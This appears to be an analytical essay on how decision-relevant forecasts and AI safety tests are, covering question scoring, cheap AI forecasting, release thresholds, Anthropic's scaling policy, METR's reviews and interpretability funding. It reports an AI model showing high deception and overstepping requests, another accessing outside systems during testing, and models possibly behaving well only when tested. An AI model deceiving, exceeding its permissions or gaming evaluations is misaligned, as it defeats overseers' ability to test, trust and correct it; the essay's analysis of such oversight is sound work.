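One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lockout at 0.5%, but thought extinction would be 10% likely if the lockout happened and 0.05% likely if it didn't. The numerator of the score is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020. Dividing it by H(p), which is 0.0079, gives a score of 25%. The score is this high because half of the extinction risk this person sees comes after the lockout, an event with a 1 in 200 chance.

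The institute's questions that resolve by 2030 scored about 1.2% on average, compared with a little over 0.1% for the platform questions. McCaslin and colleagues report that the institute's questions were nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The institute's questions for 2050 to 2070 were eleven times as informative, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

The lockout question had the highest average score of the questions for 2030, at 3.55%, mostly because one person scored it at 25%. The other seven people averaged about 0.5%. The institute's other questions for 2030 still averaged 0.8%, about seven times the platform average.

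The selection of questions matters more, because the institute screened its own questions for informativeness but chose the platform questions for their popularity. It also included two questions drawn at random from those that had ranked in the bottom half of the screening. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, compared with about 0.12% for the ten platform questions. So interviews alone may not have produced better questions, and some of the improvement may be due to the screening. The researchers had collected 265 AI questions from the platforms and could have applied the same one-minute screening to them.

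The nine-fold figure also comes only from people who doubt that AI will cause extinction. The researchers gave some of the questions to 11 worried experts, whose average estimate of the risk was 17%. These experts rated a platform question, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, third among the 13 they saw, with a score of 4.2%. The superforecasters' score for it was 0.14%. Only four experts answered that question, but the gap suggests that how informative a question is depends heavily on who is judging it.

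People's answers also changed over time. Within about a year, two of the superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction roughly fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues mention recent events and the exercise itself as possible reasons. They suggest that researchers could check the method after the first questions resolve in 2030 by asking participants whether their beliefs have moved as much as they predicted.

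### A changed belief and a changed choice

The researchers wanted questions relevant to decisions, but they scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change beliefs about extinction. This score measures the answer's value to Frankel and Kamenica's bettor, who, unlike anyone who funds AI safety, gains only from having accurate probabilities.

A funder who shares the beliefs of the person who scored the lockout question at 25% is considering a grant for a safeguard that is worth its cost only if the chance of extinction is above some threshold. After the question resolves, the funder will put that chance at 10% if there was a lockout and 0.05% if there wasn't. If the threshold is 20%, even a lockout wouldn't justify the grant. If it is 0.01%, the grant is justified either way, so the funder should make it today. The answer can change the funder's decision only if the threshold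 lies between 0.05% and 10%, and the funder can't tell from the score whether it does.

A question with a very low score can also be useful to someone. The question that scored 0.02% asked whether AI systems would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own by 2030. Superforecasters learned almost nothing about extinction from it, but a consumer regulator might use the answer to decide whether to write rules on who pays when an AI buys the wrong thing.

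The score also measures the value of knowing the answer, which nobody will know until 2030. A funder choosing now can get only a forecast, and their current estimate of the chance of extinction already includes their own forecast of the answer. A new forecast helps only if it differs from theirs. If better forecasters persuaded this funder that the chance of a lockout was 5% instead of 0.5%, the funder's estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.1% to about 0.55%. That would change the grant decision if the threshold were 0.3%, but not if it were 1%.

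Questions like these could work better as alarms. A government can decide in advance what it will do if AI systems lock people out of their bank accounts, and then watch for such lockouts. AI companies similarly tie safeguards to the results of tests on their models.

McCaslin and colleagues describe finding questions as the first step in a cycle. Forecasters would then predict how much particular policies would reduce the risk, and researchers would ask policymakers whether the results were useful. The researchers could save effort by asking policymakers earlier. If an official said which grants or rules would follow from each answer, the researchers could drop the questions where every answer led to the same action.

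Some forecasts are collected for purposes other than guiding decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where an organiser of yearly surveys of AI predictions commented. Hundreds of people take part each year. The organiser said the surveys were meant to show how fast AI was moving compared with expectations and to identify the most accurate forecasters, but not to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions. The organiser had spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey, guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60, and called the decision to run it borderline.

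Knowing whom to trust can affect many later choices, so a couple of weeks' work may well be worth it. The risk is that people conclude too much from too little evidence. The organiser thought some readers were doing this with two people's high placings, given how few questions the survey asked.

### Forecasts that cost almost nothing

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' forecasts about AI. Rosenberg hopes it will identify the forecasters most worth listening to. He also wants to record what leading economists expect AI to do to the economy. Governments will probably spend billions responding, and a record would help them see which economists had been right. This is a plausible use, but governments may make their most expensive choices before the record is long enough to rely on.

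AI has changed the price of forecasts faster than any panel could. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that Metaculus's team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Choosing the systems still matters, because a team of all 274 entrants scored 12 points below the professionals.

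These systems are mostly ordinary models such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that takes them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned 35 dollars into 2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The forecasts informed trading decisions, but the winnings, like those of Hirshleifer's corn trader, came from other traders.

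For everyone else, the main change is cost. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Users could also ask the exact question they care about and add confidential documents. If forecasts become that cheap, even one that helps only occasionally can be worth having, so the post's complaint about wasted money is much weaker for future forecasts. The Swift Centre director's complaint would still apply, because officials who don't know what to ask will get little from a cheap answer.

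According to Alexander, a major open problem is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers need an even harder kind of forecast, of what would happen if they themselves took one action or another. The two kinds of forecast can be very different. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% chance of an AI disaster, or safe, with a 2% chance. A safety rule would halve the chance in either case. Governments react to warning signs, so they adopt the rule in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones.

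A perfectly accurate forecaster would then put the chance of disaster at 8.2% if governments adopt the rule and 5.6% if they don't. A minister who compared the two numbers would reject a rule that cuts the risk from 11% to 5.5%. Rosenberg says that decision-makers often find causal forecasts about policies most helpful, but that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask their experts whether the links in their trees were causal, which is fine for an early warning but not for choosing a policy.

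Funders have started to pay for relevance as well as accuracy, at least in their calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered between $100,000 and $1 million for AI that makes forecasts "more accurate or more relevant". Applicants can easily demonstrate progress on accuracy, because events eventually settle each question. To demonstrate relevance, they would have to find users and watch what those users do.

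The economist who uses forecasts to plan experiments is preparing a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and cheap AI forecasts make such trials easier to run. A department could list 200 upcoming decisions, have officials write down what they intend to do, and give them a forecast for a random half. If officials changed their plans in 25% of cases with a forecast and 10% of cases without one, the trial would probably detect the difference. To find out whether the new plans were better, the department would also have to track the outcomes.

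## Safety tests tied to the release of a model

A company can make a test decision-relevant by writing down in advance what it will do after each result. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies of this kind, and some forecasters believe they helped shape such policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's capability thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon therefore knew who would use the result, what the options were and which result would change the decision.

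### Why fix the threshold first

Suppose a developer has a finished model that will earn 100 million dollars if it is sound. There is a 5% chance that it has a serious hidden fault, in which case releasing it would do a net 900 million dollars of damage. Holding it back earns nothing. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the developer should release the model if the chance of a fault is below 10%. Without a test, the developer releases it for an expected gain of 50 million dollars.

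A safety test flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. The chance of a fault is about 30% if the test flags a model and about 1% if it doesn't. If the developer holds back flagged models and releases the rest, the expected gain rises from 50 million to 76.5 million, so the test is worth 26.5 million.

Now suppose that other people would bear 700 million of the damage and the developer only 200 million. The developer's own threshold is then 33%, so it would release the model whatever the test found, and the test is worth nothing to anybody. A rule that makes it hold back flagged models would cost the developer 1.5 million on average and spare other people 28 million. A company is more likely to accept such a rule when it has no flagged model.

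But the company can usually rewrite the rule. Releasing a flagged model would bring this developer an expected 11 million, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than that in lost trust or legal penalties. Lawmakers have begun to regulate these practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

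Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out capability levels, the safeguards required at each, and a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Holden Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it was binding.

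A pause by one company prevents less harm if its rivals do not pause. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would also give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The value of such a test therefore depends partly on what those companies and governments decide.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people had expected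 the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. Deception and overstepping do the most harm in such tasks.

The tests changed a decision, since OpenAI cancelled a release that already had a date. But OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that September. In mid-November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer in the example could replace a doubtful model with a sound one within weeks, at a cost of 10 million, it should hold the model back whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%, rather than 10%. The choice would be much harder for a company with no replacement coming and a rival about to overtake it.

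OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that lies to its users is a poor product. We would learn more about the strength of OpenAI's rules from its decision on a model that pleased customers but endangered other people. OpenAI hasn't said which test results would have allowed the release, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied a threshold fixed in advance or made a judgement at the time.

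OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. That suggests the requirements affect other decisions too, but it doesn't show that the delayed models were dangerous. Tests that flag sound models as often as faulty ones could also slow releases.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training well before release, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause came after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent that incident. Jain similarly said of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

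### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A model can speed up the building of its successors without anyone outside the company using it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that its models improve as much in one year as they would in two at baseline. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

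Anthropic's position changed quickly in the weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speed-up below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | The S-1 warns that Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended S-1 adds that this has happened before, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
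| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | The safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

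The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

METR had the best outside view of the evidence. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

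METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But it found that those models could plausibly have already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

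The public and private versions of the August report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company that sets its threshold where acting and waiting are equally good loses little by being slightly wrong about which side it is on, but its readers lose more if they learn only the side and not how far the estimate is from the threshold.

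The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the measurement. The policy asks for a comparison with the fastest progress Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, and also with the pace it would expect now without that help. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and its actual pace, 1.9 times the old one, is only 1.6 times that. So the company is close to the threshold on the first baseline and some way below it on the second. Mowshowitz notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same report and policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

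### What the threshold set in motion

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity at the threshold and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and internal tests intended to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. It will report its progress, subject to external review.

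None of these plans would make Anthropic stop training a model or delay a release. Anthropic recommends the more demanding steps for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the first filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A doubling in the pace of research, which counts as a warning under the safety policy, is therefore also good news for investors.

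Two days after the determination, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it. Anthropic had said that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists the 8 July version as current. It is too early to conclude that nothing followed, because security work takes months. Next spring, outsiders could check whether Anthropic began any of the planned measures after 10 November that it would not have begun without the determination. If there are none, the determination will have changed only the company's disclosures.

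Anthropic could fairly reply that an early warning is supposed to start preparations. METR judged the risk from the July models to be low, so halting work because of them would have been a disproportionate response to a small danger. This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers security work instead of a pause, but a weaker defence of not publishing a threshold that would trigger a pause.

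### Late, vague and movable thresholds

An early warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a company's models cross a warning threshold today and will become dangerous after 18 months of further progress at the old pace. If the company needs a year to strengthen its security, it has enough time at that pace, but if it moves twice as fast it has only nine months. METR published its judgement about the July models 16 weeks after the date it concerned. A company moving at twice the old pace would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

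The word "expect" in Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by letting the company act before benchmarks confirm a trend. But people have tended to expect too little. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders also can't check an expectation as they can a test score. Anthropic had METR leave out material that included forecasts for future models, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic therefore applies the threshold and is also the only party that can publish the evidence behind that judgment.

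Evidence for a safety claim sometimes arrives after the decision it was meant to support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument from February that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed with it because of what people had learned since the release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic was probably right about the model, but released it on weaker evidence than its report implied.

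A test also stops being useful for comparing models when every new model gets nearly full marks. The company can still learn that a model has passed, but not how much more capable it is than another.

A vague threshold can lead a company to skip the measurement and take the precaution anyway. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write a case about the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was sensible because a developer should take a precaution at almost any level of risk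 when the burden is small compared with the harm, just as the town with 200 million at stake always builds its barrier. The threshold test then has no value for that decision, and the company's testers can work on decisions where a mistake would do more harm.

Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the definitions went from simple statements to more specific ones. A more specific threshold is usually an improvement, and Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with the changes marked. But changing a threshold after seeing the result can make the test worthless. In the example, the chance of a fault after a flag is just under 30%, so a developer who responds to a flag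 by raising its limit from 10% to 30% can release the model and still claim to have followed its policy.

As one safeguard, a company could apply a stricter threshold immediately but a looser one only to models it has not yet tested.

### Threshold tests or exploratory research

A funder with 10 million dollars for AI safety might pay for a test tied to a release threshold, or for work that no one can yet connect to a decision. The usual example of such work is interpretability, where researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model when it produces an answer.

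The developer's test is easy to defend because it is worth 26.5 million at the next release, which covers its cost if the developer acts on the result. If the developer ignores the result, the funder will soon find out and can stop paying. By contrast, interpretability researchers can always say that the useful discovery is a few years away, and a funder has no set date for deciding that they were wrong.

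Suppose the same 10 million spent on interpretability has a one in ten chance of producing a perfect test, which always tells a faulty model from a sound one. If no one has built an ordinary test yet, the ordinary test is clearly the better purchase. Once it exists, a perfect test would add 18.5 million per release, so the research is worth an expected 1.85 million per release and pays for itself after six releases. A funder should buy the ordinary test first and then compare interpretability with a second ordinary test, which may add very little.

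The strongest argument for exploratory work is that ordinary tests can get worse. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that models may detect that they are being tested more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass. If the test caught 30% of faulty models instead of 80%, its value would fall from 26.5 million to 4 million, and at about 21% it would be worth nothing. Interpretability researchers might find the fault without relying on the model's behavior. If the ordinary test caught only 30%, a one in ten chance of a perfect test would be worth 4.1 million per release and would cover its cost after three releases.

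Exploratory work can also add an option, as the study of old floods did when it found the substation in the basement. The developer in the example can only release a flagged model or scrap it. If researchers understood the fault well enough to remove it for 60 million, the developer could repair flagged models and still earn 40 million from each. That would be worth another 5.4 million per release, even though the existing tests would be no more accurate.

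Anthropic's policy now includes plans to use interpretability in alignment assessments at the threshold. Someone who funded early interpretability research before September 2023 could not have named this use, because the policy did not yet exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of a loss of control depends on how well developers can look inside a model and on whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Better interpretability is of little use to a company that would release a model even if it found a problem.

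The one in ten chance of success is also invented, and a funder has no good way to estimate the real one. It is easier to calculate how high the chance must be for the research to be worth funding. If the developer will make ten more releases while the discovery is still useful, the chance must be above about 5%. With two releases left, it must be above 27%. OpenAI released versions of Astra in September and November, and at that rate ten releases would take under two years. Frequent releases therefore favour exploratory research that produces results soon, but a discovery that takes five years may come too late if the forecasters who expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027 are right.

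The same questions apply to measurements that a company publishes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic publishes these measurements to inform the public, governments and outside evaluators. They describe the present more than they predict the future. A legislature that wanted to limit how much research companies hand over to AI would struggle to choose a threshold if nobody had recorded the quantity. But if lawmakers never choose one, the measurements will mostly serve to keep people informed.

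A funder can also set a threshold for exploratory research, such as ending the grant after two years unless the researchers can find faults that existing tests miss. Anthropic's published safety roadmap includes ambitious research among the goals on which it will grade itself. Outsiders will learn more from the grades if the company states beforehand which grade would lead it to stop the research.
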